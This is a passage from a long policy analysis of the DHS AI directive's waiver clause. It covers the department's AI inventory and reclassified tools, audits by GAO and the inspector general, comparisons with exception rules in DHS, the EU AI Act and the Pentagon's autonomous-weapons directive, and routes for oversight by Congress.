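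Froude cites a meta-analysis of research on fake news and false memories for the claim about memory. This evidence is indirect, because reading a false news story differs from checking an address against a warrant. It supports the general claim that unverified information can stay in memory, but it cannot show how often ICE officers accept a wrong lead. ICE's reported description of face matches as definitive is more relevant, since it suggests that officers may have little reason to doubt the app.

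Froude's main example is a network of surveillance towers along the border. The AI detects people, and border agents look at each image before deciding whether to respond. Hysen had determined in 2024 that the towers did not affect rights, but said this would change if alerts sent agents out automatically. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts effectively control where they go.

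Hysen seems to have the better argument about the towers, because an agent can look at the picture and see whether it shows a person. Froude's argument applies better to outputs that are hard to check. An officer can quickly confirm that ELITE copied an address correctly from a warrant, but cannot tell from the copy whether the person still lives there. If officers rely on a confidence score to judge that, they need to know how the software calculates it and how often it is wrong.

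Hysen also told CBP to apply the required safeguards to the towers anyway, because of public interest in them. DHS could do the same for ELITE without conceding that it is high-impact.

### The April deadline and the late update

OMB's deadline for the safeguards passed on 3 April 2026 without a public update from DHS. The Justice, Commerce, Transportation and Health departments were also late, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. DHS had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which probably slowed its work. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected this as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

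DHS probably finished updating the inventory in June and published it in July. EconoTimes dates the update to 12 June, while FedScoop reported that DHS posted it in July. The spreadsheet that Froude links to has 12 June in its file name and sits in a July folder on the DHS website.

Because of the delay, the record does not show whether ICE completed the safeguards for Mobile Fortify by 3 April. If it did, DHS was merely late to publish. Otherwise, OMB's rules required ICE to stop using the app or obtain a waiver. DHS announced neither, and the app was still in use in June.

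The update also changed the status of several tools. In the table, "none reported" means that FedScoop found or mentioned no published reason.

| Tool | Component | Change | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | CBP | No longer high-impact; safeguard information deleted | None reported |
| Consular Consolidated Database | US Citizenship and Immigration Services | No longer high-impact | Output is not a principal basis for decisions; the tool is an advanced search function |
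| License Plate Capture and Analysis | ICE | Moved from deployed to pilot; safeguard information deleted | None reported |
| Answer Engine, a screening tool | Transportation Security Administration | Raised to high-impact; safeguard information added | None reported |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services | ICE | Listed as deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | None reported |
| Hurricane Score | ICE | Retired | None reported |

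There is an innocent explanation for the deleted information. OMB's reporting guidance requires answers about safeguards only for high-impact tools that are fully deployed, so CBP no longer had to fill in those fields once it had downgraded its traveler identity tool. But OMB did not tell agencies to erase existing answers, and erasing them removed evidence that CBP had carried out the work. Tom Bowman called it possibly "the most troubling entry in the set".

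The license plate tool is arguably more worrying. ICE had been using it since September 2025, and its safeguards were all "in progress" in January. Moving it back to a pilot exempted it from the mandatory safeguards without a waiver, if ICE also met OMB's limits on the pilot's scale and duration. ICE may have reduced the program, but it published no explanation that would let anyone check.

The department exempted the Consular Consolidated Database on the written grounds that it is "advanced search." That description seems incomplete, since officers use the database to screen visa applicants and it includes face recognition for detecting fraud. But even a disputable explanation is useful, because critics can challenge it. They have no comparable explanation to challenge for the traveler identity tool.

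DHS also increased protection in one case by moving a tool into the high-impact category. Bowman praised ICE's translation entry for disclosing the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them, but pointed out that ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified tools around the deadline, moving uses out of the high-impact category in April.

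### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the inventory before. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended that DHS include all the required information. DHS agreed and submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of progress, but GAO still found gaps. According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information.

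That is an improvement, but GAO checked whether the information was there, not whether the tools worked or the classifications were right. Because "in progress" counts as an answer, an entry like Mobile Fortify's could be complete even though ICE had completed none of the safeguards. GAO also made its finding months before the update in which DHS components deleted safeguard information.

In an audit published in February 2025, the department's inspector general found that DHS had omitted 66 AI uses in its internal inventory from public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. By comparison, the public inventory for 2023 had only 67 entries in total. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that the omitted uses included ICE's face recognition system.

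DHS appears to have fixed much of this before the audit came out. Hysen wrote in December 2024 that the department had reviewed its undisclosed uses again and could publish at least some information about every use the rules covered. The public inventory had more than doubled since 2023. The audit is therefore better evidence of how DHS behaves under little scrutiny than of what its inventory contains today.

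In an October 2026 analysis for *Just Security*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued, according to EconoTimes's summary, that the inventory doesn't give people outside DHS enough information to judge how risky a given tool is or what harm it does. This issue is different from GAO's finding but compatible with it, because the inventory can have an answer in every required field and still not show how often Mobile Fortify identifies the wrong person.

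OMB's 2024 memorandum explicitly required agencies to check whether a tool performed worse for some demographic groups, but the 2025 version does not, according to EconoTimes. Under the earlier rule, Hysen's staff found in 2024 that ICE had not tested Hurricane Score enough for bias. They worked with ICE to compare the tool's scores with whether people actually absconded, and found no meaningful differences in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin.

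### Whether the inventory lists a waiver

DHS promised to record waived safeguards in its inventory, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. No published account of the inventory mentions a waiver, and the January entries for Mobile Fortify and ELITE contain none.

The Energy Department has written such an entry for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. In the field on independent review, Energy wrote that its chief AI officer had waived the requirement and reported this to OMB. But Energy had also classed the tool as not high-impact, so it probably did not need the waiver.

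A waiver could legitimately be missing from the DHS inventory, because OMB lets agencies withhold uses that they cannot lawfully disclose. Agencies may not withhold uses to avoid embarrassment or hide violations of the law, and they must still publish how many withheld uses have waivers and how many safeguards they waived for each. DHS does not appear to have published these counts. Most likely, DHS has granted no waivers, because it had easier ways to keep tools running. ELITE did not need a waiver after its determination, and the license plate tool would not need one if it is a genuine pilot.

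### What this suggests about the new power

If DHS treats its prohibitions as it has treated OMB's safeguards, officials will rarely issue formal waivers and will more often conclude that a rule does not apply, as they did for 46 tools in January. They could do the same with the prohibitions that depend on the word "improper" by deciding that a use is not improper.

The ban on relying solely on AI leaves less room for this, and it might matter first for Mobile Fortify. ICE could say that its officers always consider something besides the match, but it would need an exception if it wanted a match alone to be enough for an arrest. DHS's record gives little reason to expect a detailed public explanation of such an exception. The ELITE entry, one of the fuller justifications DHS has published, is a single paragraph. Reporters and researchers could compare it with officers' testimony only because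 OMB's rules led DHS to publish it. The waiver clause, as reported, has no similar publication requirement.

These comparisons have limits. Exempting a tool from an impact assessment is a smaller step than permitting something the department has expressly forbidden, and a chief AI officer might be more reluctant to approve the latter. The chief AI officer has also changed since 2024, when Hysen made the determinations after reviews by lawyers and experts in each component and then by the department's privacy and civil rights offices. McCord, who held the post when DHS published the January inventory, has since left. Nobody outside the department knows whether the next officer will ask for the same reviews.

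## How other technology bans allow exceptions

The waiver clause lets the chief AI officer decide most questions about an exception. Other rules on sensitive technology settle more of these questions in advance, including who approves an exception, on what grounds, for how long, and who is told about it. Three of the rules compared here come from DHS itself, and two come from the European Union and the Pentagon.

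### Urgent approvals under the face recognition directive

In September 2023 DHS issued Directive 026-11, which set rules for face recognition across the department. The CIO and the head of the relevant component both had to approve each use. Face recognition could not be the sole basis for enforcement, and the department promised not to use it for wide-scale monitoring. Human examiners also had to review possible matches before anyone acted on them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

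The directive allowed faster approval when urgent circumstances required a new use of the technology. The head of a component could ask the CIO in writing for a provisional approval lasting 30 days. The text that HSToday quoted also required notice to the under secretary in charge of policy, the department's privacy chief and its civil rights office.

This exception sped up approval, but a provisionally approved use still had to comply with the directive, including its bans. Suppose the Secret Service had a photo of someone who had threatened a visiting president, and wanted to search for that person with a system it had never used. The CIO could have approved the search the same day, but agents would still have needed more than a face match to make an arrest.

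The 30-day limit applied only to starting the compliance work, not finishing it. A component that opened its privacy paperwork on the 29th day would have met the deadline after using the system for a month without a completed review. The passage HSToday quoted also does not prohibit renewing the approval. The privacy and civil rights offices had to be notified of the approval but could not veto it.

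Even so, the directive named the offices that had to be told, while the 2026 waiver clause names none. Leaving out the privacy office would clearly have violated the directive.

### Whether the face recognition directive is still in force

DHS took Directive 026-11 off its website soon after 14 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*, which relied on *Wired*'s reporting. The department's page about the directive is now labelled "archived content".

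The department's answer to an oversight body is better evidence than the missing document, which proves little because agencies often reorganize their websites. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, studied face recognition at airport checkpoints and tried to establish whether the directive was still official policy, but DHS could not confirm that it was. In their May 2025 report, the board's staff recommended that DHS say whether the directive was controlling policy or adopt a similar one, as EPIC (2025) noted. If DHS staff had still been following the directive, the department should have been able to answer easily.

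In a lawsuit over the department's immigration enforcement, Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. The alleged date fits the website evidence if DHS removed the page shortly after withdrawing the policy. The complaint also describes agents stopping a teenager on a bike near a high school. The teenager claimed to be 16 and a US citizen but had no ID, and one agent asked another, "Can you do facial?"

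The directive had no special protection for children, so it might not have prevented that scan. But it would have barred agents from detaining the teenager because of a match alone. If the lawsuit is right about the rescission, that protection now depends mainly on the similar ban in Directive 139-08, which the chief AI officer can waive. The rescission would also have ended the older directive's bias testing and US citizens' right to opt out of face recognition outside law enforcement.

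The episode provides some support for formal waivers. A waiver under the new clause at least requires a written record of the reasons, and it can be limited to one tool. DHS seems to have dropped a whole set of face recognition rules, or stopped treating them as binding, without telling even a federal oversight board. But DHS could still do the same again under the clause, because it can withdraw any of its directives.

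The privacy office may also fail to act when a rule requires it to. According to EPIC, the board's staff found that the chief privacy officer had not carried out a review of airport face recognition that Directive 026-11 required. The notice duty in urgent cases depended on the same office.

### CBP's own AI directive

Homeland Security components can have their own AI rules. Fast Company's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI* reports that an AI directive from U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) became public after a records request. What appears to be the same document, dated September 2025, sets out how CBP staff must review, approve and track AI from planning to retirement (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2025). It requires impact assessments for systems that affect civil rights, safety or access to services.

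CBP bans its staff from using AI for unlawful surveillance, as the sole basis for a law enforcement action, or to target or discriminate against people. "High-risk" AI needs special approval. Fast Company reported that the rules include several workarounds, and its sources worried that these could allow misuse of AI as border enforcement becomes more militarized.

Special approval is an exception that lets an agency use something risky but permitted after a closer review, while a waiver lets the agency do something its own rules forbid. Approval can be too lenient, but it does not require anyone to decide that a ban should not apply.

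If the department's chief AI officer waived Directive 139-08's ban on relying solely on an AI output, CBP's own ban might still apply to its officers. However, the waiver clause covers "implementing policy", and CBP's directive probably counts as that because CBP issued it after the department's directive and on the same subject. If it does, one waiver could remove both bans. Otherwise, CBP would also have to change its own rule, which would involve a second set of officials.

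CBP's own ban on surveillance would provide less of a backup if the department waived its ban. As Fast Company described them, CBP's ban covers unlawful surveillance, while the department's also covers surveillance that is lawful but improper. A waiver could therefore let CBP conduct lawful but improper surveillance without violating its own ban.

CBP's directive also explains how the agency handles reports of prohibited AI use. A secret waiver would undermine this process. Suppose a CBP analyst reports that officers are detaining people based solely on an AI output. If the chief AI officer has waived the ban without telling staff, the analyst has reported something the department allows. Employees who cannot tell violations from authorized exceptions may eventually stop reporting. DHS could avoid this by telling the staff who handle these reports about every waiver, even if it withheld the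 details from the public.

### The ChatGPT exception at CISA

The smallest of the five exceptions has the best-known results. In 2025 DHS blocked most employees from using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Madhu Gottumukkala, who joined CISA that May and led it as acting director, asked the agency's own CIO's office for special permission to use the chatbot, and the office granted it.

Politico reported in January 2026 that Gottumukkala had uploaded CISA contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were not classified, but they were marked "for official use only". The uploads triggered automated security warnings in August 2025, according to officials who spoke to Politico, and senior DHS officials then reviewed whether they had caused any harm. The department has not published the result.

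CISA described the use of ChatGPT as short-term and limited, with DHS controls in place. It said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. That date is hard to reconcile with the August warnings, unless they came some time after the uploads. Nick Andersen replaced Gottumukkala as acting director in February 2026, and DHS moved Gottumukkala to a headquarters post. The department did not publicly attribute the move to the ChatGPT use.

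The permission lifted a technical block on one website but did not change the rules on handling sensitive documents. A person with special permission to use a tool may easily assume that it covers every use. A waiver of a prohibited use would carry the same risk. For instance, if the chief AI officer let ICE rely on face matches alone to identify people at one detention center, officers elsewhere might hear that the matches were now good enough. The written waiver would need to state where it applied, and the officers would need to read it.

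Gottumukkala's request also put the CIO's office in an awkward position because it came from the head of the office's own agency. The office may have had good reasons to agree, since the leader of a cybersecurity agency could reasonably want to understand a tool that millions of people use. But an official is poorly placed to refuse a request from the person they report to, and the department's chief AI officer could face similar pressure if the secretary supported a waiver request.

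Perhaps the most important difference is how DHS learned of the problem. Security software can detect that a marked document has left the network, regardless of who sent it or what permission they had, but no similar software can detect that an officer arrested someone solely because of an AI output. An auditor would have to read case files and interview officers to find that out, and by then the person might have been deported. The two also differ in whom a mistake affects. A mistake under the ChatGPT exception mainly exposed the government's own information, while a mistake under a waiver of the sole-basis ban would harm someone outside the government.

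### Live face recognition by police in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. In practice this usually means cameras that compare the faces of passersby with a watchlist. The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025. It has three exceptions, and police may use each only when strictly necessary:

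- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can use these exceptions only if their member state passes a law allowing it, and that law can be stricter than the act. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They must then get authorization for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to the time, area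 and people strictly necessary.

In an urgent case, such as a report that a kidnapper is taking a child through a railway station, police can start the matching without authorization but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs.

The deletion rule gives police a reason to be careful about claiming urgency, because they can lose what they collected. But officers may have stopped and searched several people before a judge refuses, and deleting the face matches does not undo those searches. Police only have to ask the judge within 24 hours, and the answer can come later.

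The act also has a rule that closely resembles the department's ban on sole reliance. No one may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of live face recognition. This rule applies even when a court has authorized the system, and the act has no procedure for lifting it. The EU therefore treats the rule as a condition of the exception, while the chief AI officer at DHS can waive the department's version.

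Police must report each use, without sensitive operational details, to the national data protection authority and the body that supervises AI products. Those authorities report annually to the European Commission, which publishes combined figures. The public should therefore be able to learn roughly how often police use the exceptions, but not whom they were looking for.

Many civil liberties groups in Europe wanted a complete ban and regard the exceptions as too generous. Their concern is understandable, since a city has to install the cameras and software before it can use them in an emergency, and the equipment then remains available for other purposes. By the groups' standard, the DHS clause would look much worse than the European exceptions, which are limited to three listed purposes and require an outside decision-maker.

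The EU's rules also have large gaps. The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of organization uses it. The ban covers only live identification, so police who search recorded footage face different and generally lighter rules. The act's explanatory text excludes border control areas from publicly accessible places, so the ban would not stop face matching like CBP's at a passport desk.

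The department's directive covers AI in its intelligence offices and national security systems, while the EU's law may not apply to intelligence agencies at all. But a single official, the chief AI officer, can waive the directive there too. Which of the two protects people better depends on how often DHS grants waivers, and the public may have no way to find out.

The act also has the advantage of being a law, which a police force cannot rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. DHS could not get the same protection by editing Directive 139-08, because even perfect waiver conditions would last only as long as the department wanted to keep them.

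### The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is closer in legal form to the Homeland Security policy because both are internal policies. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review many of the weapons.

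The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out two stages of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially.

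Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as a ship's defensive gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive requires the acquisition under secretary to ensure that officials document any exemption finding before development and again before fielding. This resembles OMB's determinations for high-impact AI and carries a similar risk that officials will avoid the review by interpreting the exemption too broadly.

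The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023), but the legal review must still take place. The waiver also seems to leave the rest of the directive in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive separately requires tests of a weapon's hardware and software, training for its operators, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

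Suppose an enemy began using a new kind of drone against American troops, and an army laboratory had a promising autonomous interceptor that could also attack the vehicles launching the drones. The deputy secretary could let the army field the interceptor without waiting for three officials to approve it. The army would still have to test it and have its lawyers check that it was lawful.

This waiver is powerful, and "urgent military need" is vague. But the deputy secretary is the department's second-highest official and outranks the two under secretaries who take part in each stage of the review. The equivalent at DHS would be its deputy secretary, not the chief AI officer. A higher rank does not guarantee better judgment, but it limits how many requests reach the decision-maker and makes it harder to blame a subordinate for a bad decision.

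It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. Outsiders would need a count of waivers as well as reviews to tell which.

Congress has since fixed part of this problem. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text of the section.

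Under the provision, Congress learns of a waiver after the fact and cannot block it through this process. The committees need not publish the notice. The waiver has no maximum length, but having to write down an expected end date will probably make officials think about when it should end. The duty to notify Congress also applies to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by reissuing the policy under a new number.

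On 5 June 2026, as part of NSPM-11, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year afterward. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to use their own judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the once obscure directive as central to an argument in Washington about the use of AI in military operations.

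The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline for updating it, or completed an update without releasing it. A revision could widen the waiver or drop the urgency requirement, but it could not by itself remove the duty to notify Congress.

### Ordinary and unusual features of the DHS clause

Several features that critics dislike in the DHS clause are common. The Pentagon also lets an internal official decide on exceptions, as did Directive 026-11. Of the five exceptions, only the EU's clearly requires approval from an independent body. Urgent exceptions also normally begin before anyone outside the agency knows about them. Requirements to record reasons and obey higher law are ordinary too, so DHS deserves no special credit for either.

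The DHS waiver has no maximum length, and the Pentagon's does not seem to have one either. But the Pentagon must tell Congress how long it expects a waiver to last, while DHS has no reported duty to estimate this or to tell anyone outside the department.

Waivers as broad as the DHS clause are much harder to find elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes the clause as covering the whole directive and not depending on an emergency. Directive 026-11 allowed a faster approval, the Pentagon's waiver removes most of a review, and the ChatGPT permission unblocked one tool. The EU allows exceptions to an outright ban, but only for three purposes. OMB's waiver rule also covers many kinds of AI, but it limits the grounds for granting a waiver.

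DHS could reasonably argue that the grounds for a waiver should be fairly open. People who write a narrow policy, such as one on face recognition or weapons, can guess what sort of emergency might justify an exception, but a policy covering all AI also applies to cases nobody has thought of. Still, the DHS policy has no time limit on waivers and no duty to notify someone, and DHS could require both without predicting those cases.

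Under the department's order against DeepSeek products, an agency that wants an exception has to explain why it needs one and outline what else it will do to reduce the risks, according to ExecutiveGov. If DHS applied the same approach to itself, a component that wanted to rely solely on AI for some decisions would have to offer a substitute safeguard, such as a human review within a day for anyone who objected. Published accounts of the waiver clause don't mention such a requirement.

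In the table, "none reported" again refers to press accounts of the DHS clause.

| Rule | What the exception lifts | Who approves | Grounds | How long | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS Directive 026-11 (possibly rescinded) | The normal approval process for a new use of face recognition | DHS CIO, at the written request of a component's head | Urgent circumstances | 30 days | The policy under secretary, the privacy officer and the civil rights office |
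| CBP's AI directive | Special approval lets high-risk AI go ahead; reported workarounds | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Block on ChatGPT at CISA | The block on one tool | CISA's CIO's office, reportedly | Not public | Temporary, with no public end date | No outside notice known |
| EU AI Act (national security excluded) | The ban on live face recognition by police in public places | A court or independent authority | Three listed purposes, when strictly necessary | As the authorization specifies; in urgent cases police must apply within 24 hours | Data protection and AI supervisors; the Commission gets yearly reports |
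| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Most of the senior review | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | No maximum known | Congressional defense committees, within 30 days |
| DHS Directive 139-08, Revision 01 | Any requirement, including prohibited uses | Chief AI officer, in coordination with relevant officials | None reported | None reported | None reported |

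## Who could review or stop a waiver

Several bodies could investigate a waiver or get it reversed, but most would first have to find out about it, because DHS has no reported duty to announce waivers.

### The secretary, the governance board and the rights offices

Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, could stop a waiver most easily. As head of the department, he can tell the chief AI officer to withdraw a waiver, or he can have the waiver clause deleted from the policy. But the clause, as reported, does not require the officer to inform the secretary, and a secretary who wants a program to go ahead has no reason to object.

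The department's AI governance board, whose members should include a range of officials, would probably give a waiver a proper discussion if one reached it. However, OMB gives these boards a coordinating role and no vote on waivers.

The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now has to ensure that it "complies" with them, FedScoop reported. The change matters most for tools that are lawful but intrusive. If ICE merged license plate records, court filings and social media posts into one profile of each person, each source might comply with the rules while the profile revealed far more than any of them did separately. The privacy officer could have objected to that loss of privacy under the old wording, but would now have to find a rule that the profile breaks, and the chief AI officer may have waived that rule.

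DHS cannot fully remove the older duty, though, because it is also in a statute. The Homeland Security Act makes the privacy officer responsible for ensuring that technologies "sustain, and do not erode, privacy protections". The act also gives the officer access to the department's records and lets the officer report to Congress without the secretary's edits. The privacy officer could therefore still object to a waiver and tell Congress about it, but could not veto it.

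The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints and advises the department on how its programs affect people's rights. By law, it oversees compliance with the Constitution, statutes, and the department's policies. A waiver would reduce what the office could enforce, because officials acting under a valid waiver are not violating the policy.

The office also has far fewer people. In March 2025 DHS moved to dismiss most of the office's staff, along with the staff of two ombudsman offices. The department called these offices "internal adversaries that slow down operations", according to NPR's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026). Advocacy groups led by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights sued, arguing that DHS could not close offices Congress had created. It is unclear how many people the civil rights office employed by late 2026,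 or whether a court had issued a final ruling in the lawsuit.

DHS cut the detention ombudsman's office at the same time. That office had more than 100 employees at the start of 2025 and five a year later, and by May 2026 it was winding down. DHS blamed a lapse in funding, but NPR pointed out that the funding law did not require the closure. Hendrix described the civil rights office as "severely diminished" and noted that DHS had relied on it to check that its AI complied with civil rights rules. Even if the chief AI officer consults the civil rights office about a waiver, it may not have enough staff to investigate the tool.

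### The inspector general

Directive 139-08 does not cover the Office of Inspector General, so the chief AI officer cannot use the directive to control how that office uses AI. The exemption does not stop the inspector general from auditing AI use elsewhere in the department, including any waivers.

The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, has a broad legal right to see the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. He could audit a waiver to find out whether its written reasons were true, whether the chief AI officer consulted anyone, and what officers did afterward. He can publish the results and recommend changes but cannot cancel a waiver.

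Published findings sometimes prompt changes, though the changes may not last. CBP began overhauling its controls on access to computer systems after an audit found weaknesses (Wilkinson, 2026, *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*). In 2023 Cuffari's office found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken federal law in buying and using phone location data without warrants. ICE ended its program that year, but lawmakers say contracting documents show that it has since resumed the purchases (FedScoop, *Alleged ICE, DHS location data purchases under scrutiny by Democrats*). DHS had also not carried out a recommendation to write a department-wide policy on such data.

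The larger problem is auditors' access to records. In a letter to Congress on 2 March 2026, Cuffari wrote that DHS had "systematically obstructed" the office's work. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* listed seven systems to which the department had blocked access, including a portal with data on border arrests, detentions and releases. Auditors would need this kind of record to check whether officers had arrested people solely because of an AI output. ICE also revoked auditors' access to an enforcement database they had used for a decade.

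DHS replied that Cuffari had not supplied the information it needed to grant access, and that the inspector general's office was entirely responsible, according to La Raza's *El DHS bloqueó investigaciones por abusos de ICE* (2026). Some of what DHS asked for would have been hard to provide. In one case, it wanted details of a criminal investigation shared with people who might be connected to that investigation, La Opinión's *Inspector General acusa al DHS de frenar 10 investigaciones internas* (2026) reported. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, also asked for a list of all the inspector general's open matters to judge whether some audits should close.

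Mullin has since replaced Noem, and it is unclear whether the department has restored access. In August 2026, the inspector general's office said that a policy from Noem's tenure had hampered an investigation of FEMA employees who skipped homes with Trump signs (Newhouse, 2026, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*).

The secretary can also lawfully stop some audits. The U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Homeland Security* puts the inspector general under the secretary's control when an audit requires sensitive information about intelligence, counterterrorism, ongoing criminal investigations or certain other subjects. The secretary may prohibit such an audit on certain grounds. A formal prohibition requires notice to Congress, so Congress would at least learn that DHS had blocked an audit. Cuffari said the department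 had not invoked this power in the 2026 dispute. The power would be most useful to DHS for blocking an audit of a waiver for an intelligence tool, since OMB's safeguards do not apply to those tools either.

### OMB and GAO

OMB has more power over the department than any auditor. It can question a waiver during its accountability reviews, put pressure on the department's budget, or write a government-wide rule that the waiver would violate. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days when their chief AI officer changes or the post becomes vacant, so OMB should know who holds the waiver power at DHS, even though the public does not.

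OMB would receive an automatic report only if DHS waived one of OMB's own safeguards. OMB also works for the same president as DHS and has told agencies to adopt AI faster. It is more likely to object to a sloppy waiver than to a harmful but well-documented one.

GAO works for Congress, so it is more independent. It can examine whether DHS follows its own policy, and a committee can ask it to do so. Like the inspector general, it can only recommend changes. It also depends on agencies' cooperation. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that during an 18-month audit of how DOGE handled data, four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not engage with it. GAO can sue for records but has rarely done so.

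GAO is reviewing a summer hack of a DHS information network and other security incidents. *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the review, that GAO is expected to find that the department was slow to notify Congress. If so, DHS might also report waivers late, even if it were required to report them.

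### Congress before and after the midterms

No public bill or hearing appears to be devoted to the waiver clause. The closest proposal is a January 2026 bill from members of the House Homeland Security Committee that would limit biometric apps such as Mobile Fortify. If Congress passed it, the chief AI officer could not waive those limits.

So far, Democrats have mostly written letters. In late November 2026, 27 House Democrats led by Delia Ramirez of Illinois wrote to 12 companies that sell technology to DHS, including Palantir, Clearview AI, NEC and Thomson Reuters, which supply several of the department's most disputed tools. The lawmakers asked for a list of all contracts since the start of Trump's second term, unredacted copies, and the companies' data-handling policies. They also asked whether anyone had proposed or used nondisclosure agreements, according to Miller's *House Dems demand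 clarity on Homeland Security tech contracts*.

The published accounts of the letter do not mention waivers, and a company might not know that one existed. But a contract could show that DHS had bought a tool for a purpose the directive forbids. A committee could then ask the department whether it had a waiver.

The lawmakers turned to vendors partly because DHS had not answered them. At a committee hearing on 18 November, Ramirez told Mullin that the department had ignored ten of her oversight inquiries, five of them during his tenure, according to Biometric Update's *US House Democrats seek records from 12 DHS surveillance vendors*. ICE had earlier canceled a briefing on location data for Senator Ron Wyden's office a day before it was due, according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Lawmakers Demand Probe Into DHS Warrantless Location Tracking*.

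These requests will carry more weight in January 2027, when Democrats, who won both chambers in the November midterms, take control of the committees that can issue subpoenas and compel testimony. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has already told DHS to preserve its records and gave it until 2 December to answer earlier requests. It is not publicly known whether the department met that deadline. A committee could demand every waiver under Directive 139-08. DHS might resist or negotiate over redactions, and a court fight could take months, but the department would find the question harder to ignore than it does now.

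Changing the rule itself will be harder. Trump can veto a bill that abolishes the waiver power, and Biometric Update noted that DHS can keep spending money from earlier multiyear appropriations. A requirement to report waivers to Congress is more likely to pass, especially as part of a large spending or defense bill that the president wants to sign. Congress has already imposed such a requirement on the Pentagon this way.

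A dispute over visits to detention centers shows how DHS might respond to a condition on its funding. An appropriations law let members of Congress visit without warning, but DHS demanded seven days' notice. After Judge Jia Cobb blocked that policy in December 2025, Noem reissued it and said that only money from a separate law would pay for it. Cobb blocked the new version too, and Noem issued an identical one the same day, citing a lapse in funding. In March 2026 Cobb halted the restrictions again, according to Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026). Law360's *Judge Stays ICE Oversight Visit Case Pending Appeal* reported that the judge later paused the case while the administration appealed. If Congress restricts waivers through a spending bill, the restriction should therefore cover all of the department's money.

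### The Accardi doctrine

People harmed by a government agency can sometimes argue that it broke its own rules. The principle comes from the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy*. Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals for relief. Regulations required the board to use its own judgment, but Accardi alleged that the attorney general had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included him. The Court held that Accardi should have a chance to prove this. The attorney general could change the regulations, but had to follow them while they were in force.

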